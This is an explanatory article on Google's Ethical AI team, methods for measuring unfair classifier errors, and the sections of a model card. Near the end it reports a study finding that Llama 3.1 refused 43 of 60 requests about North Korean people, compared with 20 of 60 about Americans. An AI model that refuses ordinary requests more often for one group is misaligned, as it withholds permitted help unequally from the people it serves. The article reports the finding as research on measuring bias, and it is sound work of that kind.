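# Google's Ethical AI team, model cards and fairness documentation: how they work and what they changed

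## The Ethical AI team and its place in Google

The Ethical AI team was a Google research group that studied how machine-learning systems treat different groups of people, and how a company can document and check such systems. Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in software that generates language, founded it in 2017. Timnit Gebru, a specialist in computer vision, joined as co-leader in 2018. The team was part of Google Brain, then one of the company's two main AI laboratories, and had about a dozen members by late 2020. Its best-known product is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model to state its purpose, test results and limitations.

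Google's other main laboratory, DeepMind, had its own tradition of safety work on the dangers of far more capable systems. The main public document from that work is the Frontier Safety Framework, a protocol for testing new models for severe risks.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Brain started in 2011 at X, Google's division for long-shot projects, to explore what modern AI could do for the company's products, according to Google DeepMind's own history of the lab. Brain researchers later invented the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can produce text). Their work was also used to rank search results and serve ads, so an error in a Brain system could quickly reach a great many people.

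DeepMind was a year older than Brain and had a different purpose, which was to build general AI, meaning a single system that can handle many kinds of task. Demis Hassabis founded it in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as he recalled in a note (DeepMind, 2019). The founders worried from early on about what such a system might do if it went wrong. Google bought the company in 2014 but kept it separate from Brain until 2023.

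On April 20, 2023, Demis Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that DeepMind and Google Brain would become one unit under his leadership. "Responsible AI", Google's umbrella term for work on fairness and ethics, stayed in Google Research, the larger division that had housed Brain, according to Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *Google DeepMind*. Google had already moved the Ethical AI team into a responsible-AI centre within Google Research in February 2021.

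Hassabis ran the merged unit until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now its chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu has taken over as senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*. Jeff Dean, who co-founded Brain and led Google's AI research during the Ethical AI team's best-known years, left the company in the same reshuffle.

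### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are those that deployed systems already do to people, such as unequal error rates, stereotyping and loss of privacy. In a notorious 2015 case, Google's own online photo service sorted pictures of Black people into a folder labeled "gorillas". The New York Times article *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist* describes this case and that of a researcher whose face an AI system could not detect until she put on a white mask.

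Catastrophic risk is the risk that very capable AI contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage, through misuse or loss of human control. For example, a model could give a malicious user working help with a biological weapon.

Present harms and possible future catastrophes call for different evidence. Researchers can measure a present harm by counting errors and comparing the counts between groups. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that has not happened, so they test what a model can do and infer what might follow. People in the field have disagreed, sometimes sharply, about which deserves the attention. After a large AI conference in 2016 where she had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees, Gebru wrote on Facebook, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world." She was worried instead about the insularity of the people building them.

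### Four terms from machine learning

A trained model is a mathematical model that makes predictions using statistical relationships learned from examples. A classifier is a model that predicts categories, such as "smiling" or "not smiling" for a photograph of a face. A test set is a collection of examples with known answers that developers keep out of training so they can test the model on new cases. A benchmark is a shared test for comparing models, usually a public test set with an agreed scoring method.

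The smile example comes from the team's history. Mitchell's first publication at Google was about making smile detectors work well for people of different races and genders. She chose smiles partly for their pleasant associations, but still had to sit through rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss gender and race. Simonite (2021) tells the story in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, an investigation for Wired.

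### How the team began

Mitchell came to the subject through errors in systems she was building. At Microsoft in 2015, she was working on an app that described the world aloud to blind users. One model she was training captioned a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". In another test, the caption for a fire at an oil depot was "great view". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full-time.

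Google had published its first research paper on machine-learning fairness a couple of weeks before Mitchell arrived. Simonite reports that managers had held up the paper while they spent months debating whether Google should publicly discuss discrimination by software at all, although the company appeared to outsiders to be embracing the field. Mitchell told him that colleagues seemed to appreciate what she said "and then nothing happened".

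Mitchell founded the team in 2017, according to a profile of her on Google's blog, and Simonite puts the founding late in that year. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked Mitchell to become their manager. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that Google had not been "feeling particularly magnanimous" and that the team existed because Mitchell pushed for it. That is a member's view, but it fits the rest of the record, in which individual employees took the initiative and management supported them later.

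In December 2017, Dean and Samy Bengio, another senior Brain researcher, suggested that Gebru come to Google. They were at an event in Long Beach, California, for Black in AI, a group she had co-founded. Several women had warned her about how the company treated women, and she hesitated until Mitchell offered to share the leadership of the team. She started in September 2018. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that two months after she arrived, Mitchell was about to quit and the group came close to "disintegrating". The team then recovered and grew to about 12 people.

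### Members and remit

AI laboratories usually hire computer scientists, and both of the team's leaders had that background, but they lobbied executives for permission to hire sociologists and anthropologists as well. They filled one search for social scientists through an open call because researchers often just hire their friends, Gebru said. The team read all 300 applications by hand so that recruiters could not screen out certain groups, then spoke briefly to twenty-odd candidates, interviewed ten on site and hired two. The CNN Business article *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* describes the resulting group as a mixture of research scientists, social scientists and software engineers.

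The reason for the mixture was practical. Mitchell argued in Google's profile of her that a team with many points of view is better able to notice when a system works less well for some people than for others. Gebru agreed, and believed her colleagues spotted problems that Google's largely white and male workforce might overlook. Neither offered measurements to support her claim.

The team's two jobs, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography *Margaret Mitchell*, were to do foundational research on AI ethics and to put that research into practice inside Google. Research came first, and the second job meant advising product groups. Team members met with these groups, commented on plans and answered requests, though they received more than they could handle. Hanna, for instance, helped work out guidelines on when researchers should record gender in a dataset and when doing so might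 entrench a stereotype. Gebru said one difficulty was avoiding being permanently "in the middle of a fire", because the team wanted to influence products early and not only react to trouble.

Mitchell and Gebru reported to Bengio, who reported to Dean. This placed the team in a research organisation, with the freedom to publish that researchers expect, but at some distance from the people who decided what to launch.

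### Other groups at Google with similar names

The Ethical AI team was a small part of Google's work on responsible AI, though outsiders often treat it as the whole. A Google spokesman told Bloomberg in 2021 that the company had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI", a figure that depends heavily on who is counted. In February of that year, Google brought ten teams together under a single head of responsible AI.

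The ML Fairness group is the easiest to confuse with the Ethical AI team because Margaret Mitchell was involved in both. Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* credits her with founding the Ethical AI team and co-founding ML Fairness. ML Fairness worked mainly with product teams, helping them test their models for unfair results. The Ethical AI team did some of this work but also asked broader questions, including whether companies should build certain systems at all.

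Jigsaw is a unit that makes tools against online threats such as harassment and censorship. Its best-known tool, Perspective, is a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, the kind of system that the Ethical AI team examined. The two groups had contact, and one of the two worked examples in the model cards paper is a card for a toxicity model.

Responsible Innovation belonged to Google's global affairs division, alongside the company's policy and legal staff. It reviewed projects against the AI Principles, the seven commitments that Google announced in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Product reviewers, such as privacy, legal and safety staff, had the narrower job of checking a particular product against company rules before launch. Both groups were part of the company's approval process, whereas the Ethical AI team gave advice.

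Simonite writes that the other Google teams working on AI guardrails had closer ties to the company's business priorities, while the Ethical AI team was "more independent and wide-ranging".

### What the team produced, 2018 to 2021

Many of the team's main publications had co-authors from elsewhere in Google or from outside it. Andrew Zaldivar, who co-wrote the model cards paper, had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and had previously fought abuse of Google's products in its Trust & Safety group, according to his Google Research staff page.

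- February 2018: *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, a training method that makes a model's predictions give away less about a person's group.
- January 2019: *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Gebru and seven others, who had posted a draft in October 2018.
- January 2020: *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a procedure for auditing a system inside the company before launch.
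- January 2020: *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, a critique of how fairness researchers use racial categories.
- February 2020: *Saving Face*, on the ethical problems of auditing facial recognition.
- October 2020: *Against Scale*, a critique of the technology industry's preference for systems that serve everyone at once.
- March 2021: *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, a proposal to manage datasets with the record-keeping that engineers apply to software.
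- March 2021: *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a survey of the risks of large language models, with Emily Bender of the University of Washington.

Google ended Gebru's employment on December 2, 2020, during a dispute over the last of these papers, but maintains that she resigned. Mitchell announced on February 19, 2021, that the company had fired her too (Fortune, 2021).

### Work from before and after Google

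Two of the projects people most often credit to the team came from elsewhere. One was Gender Shades, which Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, published in February 2018, seven months before Gebru joined Google. It showed that commercial services for identifying gender from a face were nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women. Gebru was working at Microsoft at the time, and Microsoft's service was among those that did badly.

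*Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed that developers record how they made a dataset and what is in it, also came out of Microsoft. Gebru took the idea from her earlier work as an electrical engineer at Apple, where she and her colleagues studied a standard data sheet for every component they considered putting into a device. The model card grew partly out of this project. Google can claim the model card because Mitchell and Gebru developed it while on its staff, but the company has a weaker claim to the ideas behind it.

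After her time at Google, Gebru founded the research institute DAIR, according to NISO's *Dr. Timnit Gebru*. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and datasets, in August 2021. She told Tech Brew that she wanted documentation for models and datasets to become the norm within a year, and that she hoped to use Hugging Face's tools to make it easier for developers to write. Anything she achieved for model cards there is part of their history, but Google deserves credit only for having employed her when she first proposed them.

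## How unfair errors are measured

The Ethical AI team adopted an existing practice of counting a classifier's errors group by group, much of which academic researchers and other parts of Google had developed. The team's model cards were largely an attempt to get developers to use it and publish what they found.

### Four error rates

Take a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. A true positive (TP) is a person whom the model expected to repay and who did, and a true negative (TN) is a person whom it expected to default and who did. A false positive (FP) is a defaulter whom the model expected to repay. A false negative (FN) is a good borrower whom it expected to default. A two-by-two table of these counts is a confusion matrix, and it yields four error rates:

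- False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN): the share of defaulters whom the model approves.
- False negative rate, FN / (FN + TP): the share of good borrowers whom it turns down.
- False discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP): the share of approvals that go to defaulters.
- False omission rate, FN / (FN + TN): the share of rejections that go to good borrowers.

Which error rate matters most depends on a person's relationship to the system. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of surveillance, where the people running the system want few missed targets (false negatives) and the people under surveillance want few false alarms (false positives). The paper recommends publishing all four rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.

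### Definitions of fairness

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that hiding race and sex from a model is not enough to make it fair, because other information about a person often reveals them. Moritz Hardt, then a research scientist at Google Brain, presented the work on Google's research blog in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016).

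Another common idea is demographic parity, which requires the model to approve the same share of each group. Hardt and his co-authors reject it because a lender could meet the requirement by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in another. They also object that if the groups default at different rates, demographic parity would rule out even a model that made no mistakes.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes two definitions of fairness that a perfect model would satisfy. Equalized odds requires the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. Equality of opportunity is weaker and requires only equal false negative rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group, but the chance can differ between groups for people who would default.

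The paper also includes a fix that needs no retraining. The lender keeps the model's scores but sets a different cut-off for each group, sometimes with some randomness, and chooses the least costly combination that meets the definition. This only works if the lender knows each applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues think it gives lenders a useful incentive to improve poor predictions for a group, because the lender now bears more of the cost of those predictions.

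### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose the model scores two groups of 1,000 applicants each. Half of group A would repay, but only a fifth of group B would. In both groups, the model rejects 20% of the applicants who would repay, and 80% of the applicants it approves do repay. That 80% is the model's precision, or positive predictive value, which equals one minus the false discovery rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
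|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

If 400 correct approvals make up 80% of all approvals in group A, the other 100 are false positives. The model therefore approves 100 of the 500 defaulters in group A, or 20%, compared with 40 of 800 in group B, or 5%. A defaulter in group A is four times as likely to get a loan, although the model is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of good borrowers.

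Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of the group with the positive outcome), PPV is the precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model's positive predictions are always right. If the lender also required a 20% false positive rate in group B, with the same false negative rate, it would approve 160 defaulters alongside the 160 good borrowers, and precision in that group would drop to 50%.

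Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that high-risk defendants of both races went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, all from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision had to come with unequal error rates.

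Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters for a particular use, and that can't be settled by arithmetic alone. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", looks at what happens to people after they get a score. If a high score means a longer sentence, the average extra penalty for Black defendants who do not reoffend is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. The same gap would have quite different consequences in a programme that gives high-risk people extra help.

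### Combined groups and small samples

Disaggregated evaluation means calculating and reporting such rates for each group instead of as one average. Splitting the data by one attribute at a time can still miss a problem. Mitchell and her co-authors use an example from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

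An intersectional result covers a combination of attributes, such as age and gender. When the team tested a smile detector, false discoveries were much more common for older men than for other groups, while men as a whole stood out for missed smiles.

Combining attributes quickly produces many small groups. Two sexes, five age bands and six skin types make 60 groups, so a test set of 3,000 people has only 50 per group on average. If a model makes two errors on a group of 20, the measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in who was sampled, runs from about 3% to 30%. With 200 errors on 2,000 people, the interval is about 9% to 11%. Without the interval, a reader cannot tell a real disparity from noise. And if someone tests 60 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about three will look unusual by chance alone.

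Developers often leave out very small groups or merge them into an "other" category, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), and may then miss harm to those people. The paper instead estimates results for all groups with a regression, which it reports works even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Confidence intervals are also harder to calculate for small groups. A popular method, the bootstrap, recalculates the result on many random resamples of the test data, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that it is unreliable for extremely small samples. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, switches to a different formula for one of its measures when a group has 50 members or fewer.

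### Testing a toxicity classifier

Another problem for developers of comment filters is that they rarely know who wrote a comment. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) got around this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* by testing how a model treats comments that mention a group. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, and had trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of all comments, so the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

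For their test, the researchers wrote toxic and harmless sentence templates and inserted identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "white", into each one. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same sentences, so the researchers could attribute differences in error rates to the terms. They added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate to get one figure for the model's bias.

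The researchers then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the most imbalanced terms. The total gap in false positive rates fell by 29%, with almost no change in the model's general performance. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The gaps were still large, and the test covered only short, artificial sentences.

Error rates also depend on the cut-off score at which a comment counts as toxic, and many users have no cut-off because they use the scores to sort comments. Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure that also worked without a cut-off, so they started from AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Calculating AUC separately for each group can miss bias between groups. In a simulated example, a model gave inflated scores to every comment with the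 word "short", toxic or not. Its AUC was still 0.93 for "short", "tall" and "average" alike, because it ranked comments equally well within each group.

Their solution was pinned AUC, which mixes comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset and calculates AUC on the mixture. In the example, pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words. Mitchell and colleagues used it to evaluate the toxicity classifier in their model cards paper.

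Dixon's group soon reported a fault in the measure in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). The result depends on how many of a group's comments are toxic, as well as on how the model treats them. For example, a model might rank pairs of comments correctly 95% of the time, but only 70% of the time when it compares a harmless comment about one group with a toxic comment from the general sample. If half the comments in both samples are toxic, these harder comparisons make up a quarter of all pairs and pinned AUC is about 0.89. If 80% of the group's comments are toxic instead, that share falls and pinned AUC rises to about 0.92, although the model is the same. The templates avoided this problem because half of them were toxic, but real comments are rarely so balanced.

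Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced the single number with five. Three are AUC scores that keep the different kinds of comparison apart:

- toxic and harmless comments about the group;
- harmless comments about the group and toxic comments from elsewhere, where a low score warns of false positives;
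- toxic comments about the group and harmless comments from elsewhere, where a low score warns of false negatives.

The other two measures detect a general shift in scores by comparing comments of the same kind, for instance toxic comments about the group with other toxic comments. None of the five measures detects a difference if a model's scores for one group are more spread out but have the same average. The researchers also released a test set of nearly two million real comments, 450,000 of them labeled with the identities mentioned.

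### Training a model against an adversary

Measuring a gap does not close it, so *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) proposed building the fairness requirement into training by training two models against each other. The predictor learns the main task, such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The adversary is trained to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from the predictor's output.

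The adversary is trained to guess sex as accurately as possible. The predictor is trained to predict income well and to make the adversary's guesses worse. The training rule also removes any part of an income-improving adjustment that would help the adversary. If the predictor's output doesn't improve the adversary's guesses, the output contains no usable information about sex, which amounts to demographic parity. To aim for equalized odds, the researchers also give the adversary the person's true income bracket. The predictions must then reveal nothing about sex beyond what the true bracket already reveals.

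They tried this on a standard set of US census records:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| False positive rate, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate, women | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| False negative rate, men | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The method very nearly achieved equalized odds with a small loss of accuracy. But much of the equality came from making errors more common in the group that had fewer of them. The model missed more high-earning men than before and was hardly better at identifying high-earning women.

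The definitions conflict here too. In this dataset, 30% of the men but 11% of the women were high earners. By the paper's counts, precision was almost equal before the change, at 73% for women and 75% for men, but afterwards it was 51% for women and 78% for men.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions that most neural networks do not meet, and they describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy".

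### The objection from social context

Critics from the social sciences argue that all these measures assess the wrong thing. The best-known version of this argument is a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, which describes several "traps". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains three of them: developers may assess the model but not the whole system around it, reuse a solution in a setting where it does not fit, or overlook how people in an institution change their behaviour once the technology arrives. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes another, the "formalism trap", in which simple statistics cannot capture the parts of fairness that involve procedure, context and the chance to contest a decision.

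The people who designed the metrics had already conceded part of this. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical statistics and yet differ in what most people would consider fair, so no test of the statistics alone can tell them apart. Dixon and colleagues gave the example of a toxicity model that scores every comment with the word "gay" too highly. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, it wrongly removes comments from people who write about being gay. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and then publish them, those people's comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

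*Fair Enough?* replies that the measures are still useful within a broader inquiry, as long as no one treats them as a final verdict. Martin, Prabhakaran and Kuhlberg (2020), two of whom worked at Google, try to broaden that inquiry in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*. They suggest that developers model the society around a product as well as the product itself, and develop theories of cause and effect with people who see the problem differently. This is sensible but much harder to standardise than an error rate. The objection is a good reason not to certify a system as fair just because its error rates match across groups, but a weaker reason to stop measuring them, since people usually need evidence of a disparity before they can investigate its cause.

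### What carries over to language models

An error rate can only be calculated when a task has a correct answer, and writing a bedtime story or drafting a CV doesn't have one. Equalized odds therefore has no direct equivalent for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Researchers can still compare groups, test combinations of groups and report uncertainty, but they first have to decide what to compare.

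One option is to give the model multiple-choice questions, so that it works as a classifier again. BBQ is the best-known benchmark of this type. In one question, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model has to say who was unable to understand the discussion. The right answer is that there is not enough information. Other questions supply the information, to test whether the model still gives the stereotyped answer.

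Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 such benchmarks reward models for treating all groups identically, which is sometimes the wrong standard. They mention Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and point out that US law may require a shop with a no-headwear rule to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Their 16,000 questions test whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should and treats them alike when it should not. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests, more hopefully, that models may recognise the differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Results improved across ten models when they were asked to identify relevant differences before deciding.

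Good answers to test questions may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), written partly by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, compared three short tests of gender stereotypes about jobs with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user profiles and English lessons. Across seven models, using the short tests to choose the least biased one worked no better than choosing at random. Results on one realistic task mostly did not predict results on the others either, so a developer would have to test each use separately.

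OpenAI took the realistic approach further with its own users' conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the opening messages under different user names and had a language model judge whether the pairs of replies reflected a harmful stereotype. They subtracted the cases that went against the stereotype, to allow for random variation. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but in more than 2% of stories by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average hid a problem with one task, much as an average over people can hide a problem with one group. Human raters largely agreed with the automated judge about gender but less about race, which makes the racial results harder to trust. Outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same data because the chats are private.

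Newer work suggests that the design of a test can matter as much as the model. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. They had also planted artificial biases to check that their method could detect them, so the result is not just due to a weak test. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

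Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show that the same model can pass or fail a fairness test depending on the prompt. They tested one model on four combinations of gender and religion. Its rate of stereotyped words exceeded a 5% limit for all four groups when they asked it to continue a story, but for none when they asked for a personnel memo. They propose "Fairness Cards", an extension of the model card that would record the prompts, settings and scoring method behind each result.

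Intersectional analysis has also worked well for language models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined 120,000 characters invented by 12 models and found traits that looked balanced individually but were heavily skewed in combination. Newer and larger models were not consistently fairer.

Whether a chatbot refuses is the one part of its behaviour that is still a yes or no, but many bias tests discard refusals before scoring. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models how they would feel about people with mental health conditions in everyday situations, such as renting them a room. One of the models, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 requests when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. The other two never refused. The researchers then ran seven automated bias detectors on the refusals, and none identified the disparity.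 Several rated the model as less biased against North Koreans once the refusals were included, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive. One word-list detector reported a larger gap, but only because its list of hurtful words included "can", which it found in "I can't". A detector that scores one reply at a time cannot show that one group gets more refusals than another, so Kashif and colleagues recommend that developers report the refusal rate for each group.

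## What a model card contains and how one is filled in

A model card gives outsiders a model's error rates for each group, along with the information they need to interpret them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to release every model with a card of one to two pages, divided into nine sections. The core of the card is the test results, both unitary (for one attribute at a time, such as age) and intersectional (for combinations of attributes).

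Other industries had already learned to report results by group, often after people were harmed. Testers began using crash dummies with typically female features only after studies of real side-on collisions showed that women suffered serious head injuries more often than men. Women also received excessive doses of medicines that drug companies had tested only on men. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring separate trial results by age, race and gender.

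Mitchell and her co-authors hoped model cards would reach machine-learning engineers, software developers, organisations that buy AI, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions.

### The nine sections

1. Model details: who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and an address for questions. Any reader can use the developer's name to look for conflicts of interest. The version number matters most to engineers, who could otherwise rely on test results for a model that the developer has since replaced.
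2. Intended use: the tasks and users that the developers had in mind, and the uses they advise against. Software developers and buyers need this to avoid giving a model a job that looks similar but that it can't do. The idea of listing out-of-scope uses came from warning labels on food and toys. One example in the paper is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where tokens are words or pieces of words.
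3. Factors: anything that might change the model's performance, including groups of people, equipment such as cameras, and surroundings such as dim light or humid air. Developers list the factors they think are relevant and the ones they tested, and explain any difference. If they list only the tested ones, a regulator cannot tell which groups they overlooked and which they knew about but had no data for.
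4. Metrics: the measures, the reasons for choosing them, the cut-off score and the method for estimating uncertainty. Engineers and policymakers need the cut-off because a developer could pick the one that makes the gap between groups look smallest. In a digital card, Mitchell and colleagues would like a slider that shows the results at other cut-offs.
5. Evaluation data: the test sets, why the developers chose them and how they prepared them. These should be public, so that other researchers can repeat the tests, and should include difficult cases. For a model that will be used in a workplace with very similar staff, the paper suggests a second test set with children, elderly people and others from outside that workforce. A reader who knows nothing about the test set can't tell a good model from an easy test.
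6. Training data: ideally, the same details as for the test data. If the data is confidential, developers should at least describe how it is distributed across groups. This helps engineers who want to adapt the model to anticipate its biases, which they would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. All readers need this section, including people whom the model has harmed, who may be able to use the figures to seek a remedy. A developer who gives only an overall average leaves out the main thing that the card exists to show.
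8. Ethical considerations: whether the model uses sensitive data or could affect health or safety, who might be harmed and how badly, and what the developers did about it. They can also state that they considered a risk but could not estimate it. Buyers and policymakers benefit from this section, but so do the writers, because Mitchell and colleagues think the reflection is worthwhile even if it yields no precise solution. Developers who skip the section may never have that discussion.
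9. Caveats and recommendations: any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data, and what an ideal test set would contain. This is most useful to whoever tests the model next. Other readers might otherwise take silence about a group as a sign that the model works well for it.

Some sections take much more work than others. A developer can write the model details from memory, but the results by group require test data with labels for those groups, which was rare in 2018. Labels for race and gender are also sensitive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using people's own descriptions of themselves, or else saying that the labels record how someone else perceived them. They advise developers to consult privacy and legal experts about which groups they can responsibly infer.

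Developers can often find a score to compare even when a model doesn't sort things into categories. For a translation system, they could compare a standard measure of translation quality across groups of speakers. For speech recognition, they could compare the share of words the system gets wrong.

### The smile detector's card

The paper includes two completed cards. One is for a neural network that detects smiles in photographs. Researchers from Google and the University of Toronto first trained the network to recognise faces, then trained it to detect smiles and tested it on separate parts of CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photos.

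The card lists the model's intended uses as fun applications, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and describing images to blind people, with younger audiences particularly in mind. Emotion detection is out of scope because the people who labeled the photos judged whether a face appeared to be smiling, not whether the person was happy.

The results cover men and women, younger and older people, and the four combinations of gender and age. Each group has four error rates, measured at a cut-off of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling. All four rates fell between about 4% and 14%.

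The smile detector had a high false discovery rate for older men and missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's. An average over everyone would have hidden both problems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on pictures of older men and advise against using the detector for a diverse audience. They think it might suit an app that looks for "fun moments" in a photo collection, but this is debatable, since the app would also miss more of the men's smiles.

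The card's most serious gap is skin colour. It lists race and skin type as relevant factors, but CelebA has no labels for either, so the researchers could not compare results by them. Gebru had shown earlier that year, in Gender Shades, how badly face analysis could fail for darker-skinned women. The caveats section describes a better test set, with labels for skin type, camera and lighting, and it acknowledges the omission, so readers can see what is missing. But the researchers still published a completed card for a model they had not checked for the best-known problem in the field.

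The test data was also easy because it came from the same collection of celebrity photos as the training data, so the results may not hold for ordinary snapshots. The researchers called the test data a "basic proof-of-concept".

### Two versions of a toxicity classifier

The other card is for the toxicity classifier in Jigsaw's Perspective tool. Its recommended uses include helping human moderators and giving feedback to people as they write comments. Fully automated moderation and judgments about particular individuals are out of scope.

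The researchers tested versions 1 and 5 of the classifier on Jigsaw's template sentences, which they extended to cover combinations of identity terms, and scored the results with pinned AUC. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". After Jigsaw worked to reduce the bias, version 5 performed much more evenly across the terms.

The comparison is a good argument for writing a new card with every release, because a card for version 1 would have badly misled readers about version 5. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that routine cards might have helped Jigsaw find the problem sooner. This is plausible, since some users had noticed the problem in the first version, but the paper doesn't test the idea. The test sentences are also limited evidence of improvement, because Jigsaw had created them as part of its own effort to fix the model and, according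 to the card, they represent only a small set of very specific comments.

Some parts of this card fall short of the paper's own standards. The training data is proprietary, and the card describes it only as comments from forums such as Wikipedia and The New York Times, labeled by paid or volunteer raters from the public. It omits the minimum set out in the paper for such cases, a breakdown of the data by group. The ethics section lists the five values that guide Jigsaw's work and adds that the model ignores a commenter's history for privacy reasons, but it doesn't discuss who might be harmed by the model's mistakes. In the smile detector's card, the same section has only two short sentences, about the use of celebrity photos.

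### Easy to adopt and easy to fill thinly

Mitchell and colleagues described the limits of their proposal. Companies could withhold training data and proprietary methods, and developers could adapt the sections to suit their model. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on its writer's honesty, and that no standard was likely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. The researchers therefore recommended combining cards with audits by outsiders, deliberate attempts to make models fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

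These concessions made the format easy for companies to accept. A card is short, takes little work if the developer already has the results, and doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. But no section is compulsory and nobody has to check the card, so a developer can describe the model, name a few uses, give one overall accuracy figure and call the result a model card.

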